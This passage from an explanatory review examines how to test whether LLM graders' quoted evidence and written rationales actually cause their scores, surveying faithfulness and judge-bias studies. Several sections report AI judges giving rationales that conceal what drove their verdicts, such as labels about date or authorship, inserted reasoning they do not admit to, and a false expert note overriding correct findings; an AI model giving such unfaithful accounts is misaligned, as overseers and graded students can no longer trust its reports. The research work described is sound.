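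The failures look more like random variation, faulty pairs or both than like the effect of the criterion's wording. If the wording decided the verdict, both responses in a pair would usually get the same verdict, because they were graded on the same criterion. The verdicts matched in 44% of pairs, while unrelated verdicts with the same pass rates would match in 48%. (The paper gives 39.6% instead of 44%, but 107 and 112 out of 493 come to 44%.)

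The judge ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its output fairly random, and the paper does not report how often its verdict changes on the same response. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous criteria and badly constructed responses may have contributed. If Mistral-7B tried to violate a criterion but satisfied it by accident, a judge that passed both responses was right. The 62.3% of pairs without the expected reversal is therefore an upper limit on the judge's own error rate, which could be much lower. A stronger design would have clinicians grade both responses without knowing which was which, and keep only the pairs on which they see a clear difference.

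In the second experiment, the response stayed the same and Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. The judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% of 1,000 cases with responses by Gemma, and in 32.2% with responses by Llama. In most of the other cases, the judge failed the response on both the original criterion and its reverse. This happened in 82.4% of the cases with Gemma's responses.

Some of those double failures may be correct. If the original criterion requires the right dose and the reversed one requires a wrong dose, a response that mentions no dose fails both. A reversal is a fair test only if every response must meet exactly one of the two criteria, as with "gives the correct dose" and "does not give the correct dose". The paper does not report how many of its pairs met this condition.

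Bagaria and colleagues conclude that rubrics need much closer checking and that model capacity is not the problem. They tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters, so the experiments cannot support the second claim. The experiments do show how easily a grader can go wrong without anyone noticing, because the pass rate alone looks normal. An organisation can repeat the first experiment on its own grader in an afternoon, if someone checks the pairs.

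### Withholding the rubric or the model answer

A grader sometimes cites the rubric, a model answer or a source document, and an auditor can withhold these too. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* did this with three LLMs that graded 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Each LLM normally received the official grading regulation and a model answer, and the researchers then withheld one or the other.

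Agreement among the three models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.77 with both documents to 0.57 without the regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. These figures are rough because there were only 15 answers, and the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from 0.54 to 0.91.

The fall in agreement does not reliably measure how much the models relied on each document. If all three models had raised every score by 2 points without the regulation, alpha would have stayed at 0.77 even though each model depended on the regulation. Agreement could also fall a long way if only one of the three models used the document.

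The change in each model's own scores is better evidence. Without the regulation, GPT-5.4 Pro's mean score rose by 0.87 points out of 10. Without the model answer, at least one score moved by 3.5 points. Repeated runs on the same input varied much less than that on average, so the documents affected the scores.

High agreement is also weak evidence that graders use what they cite. When given all the documents, the three LLMs agreed much more than three human examiners did (0.77 against 0.36). All three LLMs also noted that Section 1023/1 was missing from the answers the examiners disagreed on most, but this doesn't show that the omission lowered the scores they gave. Testing that would require adding the provision to the student's answer and grading it again, which the study did not do.

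When the errors in a set of responses are already known, researchers can measure whether a document makes a grader more accurate. In one case from Kumar and colleagues, a chatbot was given three passages about adding a second floor to a house and replied that it could not determine the cost. A judge given only the reply found no error in three runs. When given the passages too, the same judge identified a price range in one of them. On a larger set of claims, access to the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80.

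Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho also ran something close to a sufficiency test. When the judge saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source. But the researchers selected that portion for its closeness to the claims, so the result does not show that a judge's own citations would be enough.

### The missing experiment on graders' own quotations

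No published study seems to have removed an LLM grader's own quotations from the graded text and then had the grader score it again. Wang and colleagues edited general qualities of essays, Bagaria and colleagues replaced whole responses, and the bar-exam study withheld instructions. Chuang and colleagues did remove cited sentences, but from documents that a model was using to answer questions. How much removing the cited passages changes scores in ordinary grading is therefore unknown.

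A school with good grading records can measure whether cited evidence drives its own grader's scores. For each essay, a program can use the sentence numbers to produce a version without the cited sentences, a version with only those sentences, and several matched controls, then send them all to the grader with the same rubric and settings. Neutral replacements and reversals take more work, because a person or another model has to write them, and someone has to read each edited essay to check that it still makes sense and that only the intended evidence has changed.

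## Changing the written evidence while the graded text stays the same

Deleting sentence 7 from the invented essay on closing a town centre to cars changes the graded text and also prevents the grader from quoting that sentence. Either change could lower the score, so a lower score does not show whether citing the sentence mattered.

To test whether cited evidence drives the score, the auditor has to control what the grader writes as well as what it reads. Let S(text, record) be the mean score when a grader is given a text and has to continue from a given evidence record, meaning the quotations and reasons that come before the score. T is the full essay and R is the record the grader originally wrote. T⁻ and R⁻ are the same essay and record without the cited passage.

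effect through the record = S(T, R) − S(T, R⁻)

direct effect = S(T, R) − S(T⁻, R)

The auditor measures the effect through the record by removing the passage from the grader's notes while leaving the essay intact, and measures the direct effect by removing the passage from the essay while leaving it in the notes. The mean scores below are for two hypothetical graders.

| Where the passage appears | Score | Grader A | Grader B |
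|---|---|---|---|
| Essay and record | S(T, R) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Essay only | S(T, R⁻) | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Record only | S(T⁻, R) | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Neither | S(T⁻, R⁻) | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Both graders' scores fall from 3.0 to 2.1 when the passage is in neither the essay nor the record, so the necessity effect is 0.9 for both. For grader A, the effect through the record is 0.8 and the direct effect is 0.1, so the passage affects its score almost entirely through what the grader has written down. For grader B, these two figures are reversed, so its score depends mostly on the passage in the essay, and quoting the passage adds very little.

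Grader B's rationale is still faithful, but a school that tried to improve B's scores by correcting its records would achieve almost nothing.

In this example, the two effects add up to the total fall of 0.9, but they don't have to. A grader might give credit only for a passage it has quoted and can also find in the essay. It would score 3.0 in the first row and 2.1 in the other three, so each effect would be 0.9 and their sum would be twice the total. If either the essay or the record alone were enough to earn the credit, both effects would be zero even though the passage mattered. An auditor should therefore report the scores for all four combinations.

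The auditor also has to decide what R⁻ contains. The auditor can delete the quotation and its reason and leave a gap, which tests how much the score depends on having some evidence for the claim about trade. Alternatively, the auditor can use the record that the grader writes when it sees the essay without sentence 7, in which it may quote sentence 15 instead. This tests how much the score depends on sentence 7 in particular. The ordinary removal test corresponds to the second option, because the grader writes a new record for the shortened essay.

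*Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between direct and total effects to the explanations that models give for their answers. It measures the direct effects of concepts in a question, on the grounds that an explanation should mention what influenced the answer directly. That works for finding out which facts mattered, but it doesn't show a testing body whether the written evidence itself affects the score.

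### Records that contradict the essay

An auditor can force a record by placing it at the start of the model's output and letting the model continue with the score. In two of the four combinations, the forced record contradicts the essay. The record is wrong if it lists no support for the claim about trade when the essay contains sentence 7, and its quotation is fabricated if it quotes sentence 7 when the essay no longer contains it. A grader that detects the conflict may change its score for that reason alone, so grader B's 2.2 could be a response to the missing sentence or to the false quotation.

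Some edits avoid the conflict. To measure the effect through the record, the auditor can replace the quotation from sentence 7 with another genuine quotation, the slogan about people and machines in sentence 3. To measure the direct effect, the auditor can write a record that is true of two versions of the essay. For example, "Sentence 7 reports what happened to shop takings in the next town" is accurate whether the essay says that takings rose or fell.

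The record must also not reveal the score. The reasons in the invented record include "so two claims out of three have support", and a model could assign a 3 from that phrase without using the quotations. The auditor should remove such phrases and the checklist decisions before forcing the record.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in models that navigate from images. The researchers replaced a model's written reasoning while keeping the image and instructions the same, and its decisions got worse. Because the model might have copied words such as "turn right" from the new text, they also tested plausible but wrong reasoning that still described the scene accurately. The model's decisions worsened almost as much.

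The forced version of the original record also needs its own runs. If the grader's mean score is 3.0 when it writes its record freely and 2.7 when the auditor pastes in the same words, pasting has changed the score, and 2.7 is the right baseline for the other forced records.

### Cutting, corrupting and swapping

Researchers have several ways of editing what a model has written. The table applies them to the invented record.

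| Procedure | Edit to the record | What an unchanged score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Stop after the entry on sentence 7 and ask for the score | The later entries had little effect |
| Inserting an error | Change "rose by 8 per cent" to "fell by 8 per cent" | The score does not depend on the figure in the record |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the reasons but keep their content | The exact wording had little effect |
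| Filler | Replace the whole record with dots | The content of the record had little effect |
| Swapping | Insert the record of another essay | The score follows the essay more than the record |

The first four come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions from eight tests and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. They then cut each sample off after each sentence, and also removed it entirely, and asked the model for an answer each time.

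To insert an error, the researchers had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, and the original model continued from there. In one example, 24% of television owners in a fictional population have at least four sets, and the altered sentence changed that figure to 20%. The original model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the answer choices, it picked 4.67%.

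The table gives results for four of the tests. The figures for cutting and mistakes are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the edit.

| Test | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
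| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer whatever happened to its reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point but often changed the answer. The same could happen in grading. Written rationales that don't bring scores closer to the teachers' marks overall may still change many scores, moving some towards the marks and others away from them.

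The inserted mistakes were plausible at least 80% of the time. Some of the rest may not have been mistakes, and in those cases we can't conclude anything from an unchanged answer. Paraphrasing left accuracy about the same, and filler gave no better accuracy than having no reasoning. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each sample because the last sentences usually state the answer.

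Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. In arithmetic, too, models depended less on the written steps when they were larger or the problems were easier. This is probably because a model that can answer without reasoning needs it less. A capable grader may therefore depend least on its record when judging criteria it finds easy. These models are old, though, and current ones have had far more training in writing out their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also point out that they had no independent way of knowing how the model reached its answers.

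#### Later versions of the tests

A student who appeals a grade needs information about that grade rather than an average over thousands. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts three tests to single answers, which are cutting the reasoning, paraphrasing it and replacing it with filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces all the reasoning with three dots and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes.

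When a grader's scores vary from run to run, a single changed score after an edit to the written evidence does little to show that the edit caused the change. For example, if a grader gives an essay a 3 in 70% of runs and a 2 in the rest, two runs on identical input will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

*LIFT* (2025) uses a finer measure. It replaces one step, lets the model rewrite everything after it, and measures how much the log probability of the original answer changes. Prob-Drop measures the same change after removing sentences from a document.

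After changing an entry, the auditor can let the grader rewrite the later entries or keep them fixed. *Project Ariadne* (2026) replaces one step and has the model produce the later ones again. This is realistic, but if the changed entry is "takings fell by 8 per cent", the grader might reread the essay and correct the error in the next entry. The score would then stay the same because the grader corrected the record, not because it ignored the record. Keeping the later entries fixed prevents the correction but may leave a record that contradicts itself. Running both versions shows how much the grader corrects.

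Giving a model faulty reasoning can make it answer incorrectly on a problem it would otherwise solve. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), the researchers took reasoning written by two versions of a model from different stages of training and gave it to both. Without any supplied reasoning, the versions answered 99% and 98% of problems correctly. On 10 problems that both could solve without supplied reasoning, the earlier version's reasoning led to a wrong answer. When the researchers gave the earlier version its own complete reasoning for these problems, it repeated the wrong answer all 10 times.

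A grader might similarly judge the invented essay well if it had to give the score at once, yet follow a bad record to a bad score. But the grader would still have to weigh the quotations in a list, whereas a calculation leads to one definite result.

Replacing an essay's record with another essay's record requires a control for the mismatch between the record and the text. Suppose the invented essay scores 3.0 with its own record and 1.6 with the record of an essay that scored 1. The score may have dropped because the evidence is weak or because the quotations don't come from the essay being graded. A record from another essay that also scored 3 has the same mismatch without the weak evidence. If the score falls to 2.8 with that record, the mismatch explains only 0.2 points of the 1.4-point drop.

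### Inserted reasons that the model does not admit to

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted text into the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out. An extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and a plausible version said that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model then continued its reasoning and wrote the list.

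Each model answered each of 50 requests 100 times without an insertion, 100 times with the extreme version and 100 times with the plausible one, for a total of 45,000 lists. The researchers also asked the models why the item was missing. A reply counted as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Listed the item, no insertion | Listed it, extreme | Listed it, plausible | Disclosed, extreme | Disclosed, plausible |
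|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The request was the same throughout, so the text inserted into the record caused the change, which was very large. But that text was an instruction to omit something, not a piece of evidence. A grader might follow "I must give no credit for sentence 7" and still give the same score when the record misstates what sentence 7 says. The figures therefore probably overstate the effect of changing an ordinary quotation.

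When asked why they had left out Einstein, the models often gave reasons unrelated to the insertion, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Across the three models, disclosure averaged 8% for the extreme version and 40% for the plausible one. The DeepSeek-R1 figures may be too low. The paper reports 30,000 follow-up replies, one for every list with an insertion, but DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item in 44% of its lists with the plausible version and so had no omission to explain there. If none of those replies counted as disclosure, the rate among its changed lists was about 63%.

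Even so, asking a grader to explain its score afterwards is a poor substitute for changing the record. (A label on the essay that the grader uses but never mentions is a separate problem, because the label is part of the input.)

In a case study, Hao and colleagues also found that the model attributed the omission to the user when the text was inserted in the user's request, but treated it as its own decision when the same text was inserted in its reasoning. An auditor should therefore insert a forced record where the grader would have written it. Hao and colleagues used open models because vendors of closed models do not give access to the reasoning. A school that uses a closed grader may therefore be able to force only the visible part of the record.

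### Whether graders follow their own findings

The most drastic way to cut the written evidence is to have the grader write no explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that the resulting loss of consistency depended on the judge. On the harder of the two test sets, Qwen3-30B's consistency worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3's held steady or improved. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that more capable models depend less on what they write. But the judge study measured how consistent the verdicts were, not how much each one shifted, and it changed the instructions as well as removing the explanation.

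*RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares the marks that models and experts give to students' mathematics. In two of its case studies, the judge names the student's key error and still gives too many marks. The paper concludes that the judge is better at finding errors than at turning what it finds into marks. Either the written finding had no effect, or the judge took it into account but deducted too little. Deleting the finding from the record and asking for the mark again would help to distinguish these, because a higher mark would mean that the finding had some effect.

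In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied what makes graders overlook errors. They took correct solutions to maths problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer, for instance by shuffling the steps or removing an essential one. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where only flawless work deserved a 3. The best, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83% of the damaged solutions as flawed, and GPT 5 recognised 52%. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems itself.

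In one case, a boy has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justifies its answer of 20 trucks with invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT 6 Astra gave it a 3, treated the jargon as harmless and wrote out an equation to show that the reasoning worked. Another model, which Sun and colleagues used to classify the graders' reasoning, flagged that the student had never written this equation. This criticism is a little harsh, since the solution does say in words that 20 and its double make 60. A check by hand agreed with 74% of the model's classifications.

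To test whether the right answer was causing the leniency, Sun and colleagues took damaged solutions that four open models had accepted. They replaced each model's internal activations for the answer with those for an answer that was too high by one. The verdict flipped in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model. In their written reasoning, the models also excused or overlooked the flaw much less often and rejected it more often.

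So the answer in the solution affected both what these graders wrote and what they decided. It may have changed the written reasons, which then changed the verdict, or it may have changed the reasons and the verdict separately. Grader A and grader B would both produce this result. An auditor could tell them apart by giving the grader the solution with the right answer, but replacing its written reasons with the ones it wrote when the answer was wrong.

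In GPT-oss-20B, a probe for whether the model was treating the solution as valid was at about 0.5 when the reasoning began and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The judgement was apparently not yet fixed at the start, so the written reasons could have influenced it. But the rise could also have come from the model processing the solution further as it wrote.

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, describe a method that comes closer to measuring the direct effect. They hold a written response fixed, change the prompt, for instance by adding a suggestion, and compare the probabilities the model gives to each next word. Applied to a grader, the method would hold the record fixed while the essay is edited. Any difference in the probability of a 3 would then come from the edit itself, not from a change in the record's wording.

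### Judging without a written record

A model can also score a text before writing anything, so there is a direct route from text to score. Two studies traced this route inside open models. *Beyond Scores* (2026) examined two models trained as judges, Themis and Prometheus, by introducing errors into news summaries and keeping only the pairs of original and altered summaries that received different ratings. Early layers of the network registered the error at the word where it occurred, and middle layers carried the information to the position where the rating would appear.

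Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the components that produce the ratings in five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The five tasks included rating grammar, the similarity of two sentences, and the quality of chatbot answers. They prepared pairs of equally long prompts that called for different ratings and estimated how much each connection contributed to the difference. In 21 of the 25 model-task combinations, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference.

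They then compared the components a model used for ratings from 1 to 5 with those it used for yes-or-no verdicts on the same material. They call the shared components the Latent Evaluator. To test whether it is specific to judging, they ablated it by setting its components' output to zero. In four of the models, ablating more and more of it eventually made the ratings collapse. The table shows how the full ablation affected accuracy on clinical knowledge questions, compared with removing the same number of components at random.

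| Model | Intact | Without the shared part | Without random components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 18% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79% | 82% | 80% |

In every model but Gemma-3-12B, the ablation harmed knowledge no more than random damage did, so judging and knowledge seem partly separate in these models. The separation is far from complete in the two smallest, which lost about 30 points.

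The researchers also copied the shared part's activations from a prompt that deserved a 5 into a yes-or-no prompt that would have received a "No". In Qwen2.5-7B, this reversed the verdict in at least 99% of cases on three tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it did so in 97% of cases on sentence similarity but in under 1% on a task with three possible labels. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the stage that turns a judgement into a label, but acknowledge that the judgement might also differ between formats. Their account is therefore convincing for Qwen2.5-7B and less certain for the other models. In any case, an auditor should keep the output format the same when forcing records.

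These models gave their ratings straight from the prompt. The experiments therefore show that a model can make a judgement without writing evidence, but they do not show how much the evidence influences the judgement when a grader does write it. Feldhus and colleagues leave chain of thought as an open question. Some research on the internal workings of judges uses similar terms with a different meaning. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), which covers 41 judges, reports that 82% of a bias effect is "indirect", meaning that it passes through intermediate components of the network, not through the written rationale.

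### Ten tutors and 400 grading traces

A study of human markers seems to show that cited evidence has little effect on scores. Talsania and colleagues collected 400 grading traces from ten expert tutors, who marked 100 stories by secondary school pupils. A trace contains marks out of 40 across ten criteria, comments, and highlighted passages, each linked to a criterion. They report that removing a criterion changes a score they reconstruct from the trace, while removing highlighted passages barely changes it. They suggest that markers may highlight passages mainly to justify a mark they have already chosen.

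The result about the passages follows from the formula. For each criterion, the researchers calculate

p = (1/n) × (m/M + m/M + … + m/M), with one term for each of n passages

where m is the tutor's mark on the criterion and M is the maximum. Every passage contributes the same value, so p is simply m/M. Suppose a tutor gives 2 marks out of 6 for characters and highlights four passages. The average of four thirds is a third. If a researcher removes one passage, the average of three thirds is still a third, whichever passage it was. Only removing the last one makes a difference, because the formula sets p to zero when there are none.

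The reconstructed score is 40 times a weighted sum of these values. The weights depend on how p varies between essays and on whether it can fall to zero, so removing one of several passages does not change them either. With the weights fixed, removing all the passages for a criterion has the same effect as removing the criterion. The contrast between criteria and passages therefore comes from removing a whole criterion but only some of its passages. The paper gives figures for removing criteria, such as an average fall of 34% for description, but none for removing passages.

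Talsania and colleagues also take a low reconstructed score as a sign that the tutor's judgement lacks cited support. But the score can be low because the story is mediocre. If a tutor gives half marks on every criterion and highlights several passages for each, the reconstructed score is 20 out of 40, even though the evidence is complete.

The researchers state in their limitations that the tutors' own marks stayed fixed. No tutor marked an altered story or reconsidered a mark without a highlighted passage, so the study measures neither a direct effect nor an effect through the record.

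It does show that the number of highlighted passages is a poor guide to the mark. A regression on these counts explained only 16% of the variation in total scores. One tutor highlighted four passages on characters in a story that got a third of the marks for characters, but only one passage on depth of theme in another story that got full marks. This is unsurprising because tutors highlight faults as well as merits, and a count does not distinguish them.

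Differences between the tutors also accounted for 6.8% of the variation in scores, although the degrees of freedom imply that this analysis used 183 gradings of 50 stories and not all 400. The tutors fell into two fairly stable groups by what they highlighted, with one group highlighting an average of 1.68 passages per story for accuracy and the other 0.68. A school that compares a grader's citations with a tutor's should therefore use several tutors, since two good ones may highlight different things.

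Researchers could test directly whether highlighting affects tutors' marks by giving two groups of tutors the same story, with its strengths already highlighted for one group and its weaknesses for the other. If the groups' marks differed by more than chance would explain, that would show that the highlighted passages had influenced the score.

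## Testing for influences the grader does not mention

Removing sentences 7 and 12 from the invented essay can show that they affected the score, but it can't rule out other influences. Suppose the school's software prints "Student in top set" above the essay, and the grader gives a 3 and quotes both sentences. When the line reads "Student in bottom set", the grader quotes the same two sentences but calls the support thin and gives a 2. The quotations are genuine and relevant both times, and removing them might lower the score under either label. But changing the label also changed the score, and neither rationale mentions the label.

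An auditor tests for influences the grader does not mention by keeping the essay fixed and changing a cue, which is information that should not affect the score. The *verdict shift rate* is the share of verdicts that change when the cue changes. The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of rationales that explicitly give the cue as a reason.

In a hypothetical trial, the school grades 100 essays under both labels and counts the essays for which either rationale mentions the student's set.

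| Result | Essays | Rationale mentions the set |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score with "top set" | 22 | 2 |
| Higher score with "bottom set" | 8 | 1 |
| Same score | 70 | 42 |

The verdict shift rate is 30%. The acknowledgment rate is 45% over all the essays, but 10% among the 30 essays whose scores changed. Only the 10% rate helps to show whether the rationales are faithful, because if the label had no effect on a score, the grader was right to leave it out, and a mention of it does not explain the score.

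*Beyond Accuracy* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models flagged distracting text added to 500 school maths problems, both across all trials and in failures, where a model's answer went from right to wrong. In one problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100, and the added sentence says a nearby sign displayed the number 72. GPT-4o flagged the added text in 13% of all trials and in 4 of its 19 failures. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged it in 75% of all trials but in only 10 of its 18 failures. There are too few failures to give a precise rate, but they show why the overall rate is a poor substitute for the rate in failures.

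*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) allows for variation between runs by subtracting the share of verdicts that change on a plain repeat from the share that change with the cue. If 12 of the school's 100 essays changed score when graded twice under the same label, the label would account for about 18 of the 30 changes. Even if all three acknowledgments belonged to those 18, the grader would have acknowledged the label in only 17% of them.

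### Opposite shifts that cancel

The "top set" label raised 22 scores and lowered 8, a difference of 14. If it had raised 15 and lowered 15, the average score might not have changed, even though 30 students would have received a different score because of the label or chance.

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, found this kind of cancelling in current models. He had three models score the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model scored each version 152 times. The table shows two of the comparisons.

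| Document | Gemini 4 Argon: "Chen" minus "Sergey" | Claude Sonnet 5.5: "Claude" minus rival models |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Book extract | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| Article on chess | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| Exam answer | +0.24 | +0.75 |
| Average | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The name "Chen" lowered the book extract's score by about a third of a point and raised the exam answer's by a quarter of a point, although the labels made little difference on average.

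Four documents are very few, so Popov repeated the experiment with 90 texts written by language models. All three judges scored texts labelled with a human name about 0.12 points higher than texts labelled with a model's name. About 18% of the variation due to labels was consistent across texts for Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with about 63% for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. An audit should therefore report how many scores rose and fell, as well as the average change.

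### Labels for date and author

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) applied both measures to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. The texts came in 100 pairs from ELI5, a collection of answers to questions on Reddit, and 100 pairs from LitBench, a collection of short stories. After the two texts, the researchers added a sentence that dated one to 2025 and the other to 1950, and then they swapped the dates.

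| Judge and test set | Chose the first text when labelled 2025 | Chose the first text when labelled 1950 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ELI5 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, LitBench | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, LitBench | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

Other labels attributed the texts to a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first answer 18 points more often when the first was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source than when the labels were swapped. Gemini hardly responded to the date of a story, but it chose the first story 22 points more often when the first was labelled as a human's and the second as a model's than when those labels were swapped. The difference for GPT-4o was 16 points. A grader that ignores one label may therefore respond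 strongly to another.

None of the justifications mentioned the labels, so the acknowledgment rate is also zero among the verdicts that the labels changed. The justifications instead cited qualities of the chosen text, such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

The shift rates are less certain. The paper defines them as the share of verdicts that flip, but calculates them as the differences between totals in the table, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o chose the first story in 77 pairs under one arrangement and 61 under the other, so anywhere from 16 to 62 verdicts could have flipped. For Gemini, the range is 4 to 50.

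A judge could reasonably consider both labels on ELI5, because an expert's answer is more likely to be correct and an answer from 1950 may be out of date. But then the label is a reason for the verdict and belongs in the justification. There is much less reason to consider the date of a short story.

### Six judges and six kinds of label

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and colleagues extended the test to six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives the LitBench results for two kinds of label. A shift is again a difference in how often the judge chose the first story, and "mentioned" is the share of all verdicts in which the judge acknowledged the label.

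| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (closed) | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B (open) | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Llama 3 70B (open) | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

GPT-4o's date shifts on both test sets are identical to those in *The Silent Judge*, so they are not an independent replication.

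Acknowledgment of the cues was more common on ELI5, but mostly for two judges, Gemma and Qwen. The date appeared in 46% of Gemma's justifications and the writer's education in 58%, compared with 57% and 76% of Qwen's. Both judges still shifted by more than 30 points on the date label, so mentioning a cue did not stop it from affecting the verdict.

Judges also sometimes mentioned a label that had little net effect on their scores. On ELI5, Gemma mentioned the writer's ethnicity in 25% of justifications and Qwen in 46%, but the net shifts were 0 points for Gemma and −3 for Qwen. Gender labels produced small, inconsistent shifts in every judge, and no judge mentioned the labels.

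Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that closed models, which users can reach only through the vendor, almost never mention the cues, whereas models with public weights sometimes do. Their figures support this, since no closed judge mentioned any kind of label in more than 3.5% of justifications. But most of the difference comes from Gemma and Qwen on ELI5, and Llama, which is also open, never mentioned the date on either test set. With three models in each group, the study can't show that openness causes the difference.

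Averaging the acknowledgment rates over all verdicts also makes it impossible to tell how often the judges acknowledged a cue that had changed their verdict. In the date test on ELI5, Qwen wrote 200 justifications, two for each of 100 pairs, and mentioned the date in 114. If the verdict flipped on 32 pairs, the other 68 account for 136 justifications, enough to contain every mention. Qwen might therefore have acknowledged the date in all the changed verdicts or in none of them.

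### Newer judges

Developers have since released newer models in all the families these two studies tested. GPT-4o was still available in October 2026, but Lukassen and colleagues treat it as a judge of an earlier generation. They tested it alongside five language models from 2026, using cues such as fake citations, emotional wording and the claim that 90% of people prefer one answer. After they subtracted the changes that occurred when a judge simply repeated a comparison, the cues changed an average of 8.7 verdicts per 100 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median judge of 2026. The newer judges had improved in one respect, because they hardly ever changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places.

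Authorship labels also affect newer judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate sets of 20 story elements that models had picked from a shared list. The models had written nothing, so the judges could not recognise their own writing style. Labelling a set as the judge's own selection, rather than another model's, raised its rating by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, regardless of which model had picked it. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's.

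When the ten models judged research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered scores for feasibility. Opposite shifts can therefore cancel out across criteria as well as across texts, so an audit of only the total score would miss some of them.

Not every study finds an effect. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) asked people and three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate the logic of news comments on a 5-point scale. People gave comments with faulty reasoning an average of 3.35 when the label named a human writer and 2.40 when there was no label. The models' averages differed little between labels. This may be because a logical fallacy is easier to identify than a weakness in a story. But these are averages too, so opposite shifts on individual comments could have cancelled out.

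A judge can also collect the right evidence and still follow a cue. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools for checking whether an AI agent had completed a task. They then added a false note saying an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of data into a new database as required, then deferred to the expert and failed the work.

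For the two Claude models in the study, 67% to 75% of the harmful changes followed this pattern, in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. An auditor who checked only the quotations in such a record would find nothing wrong with the evidence. To detect the problem, the auditor would have to notice that the evidence supports a different verdict, or remove the note and run the judge again.

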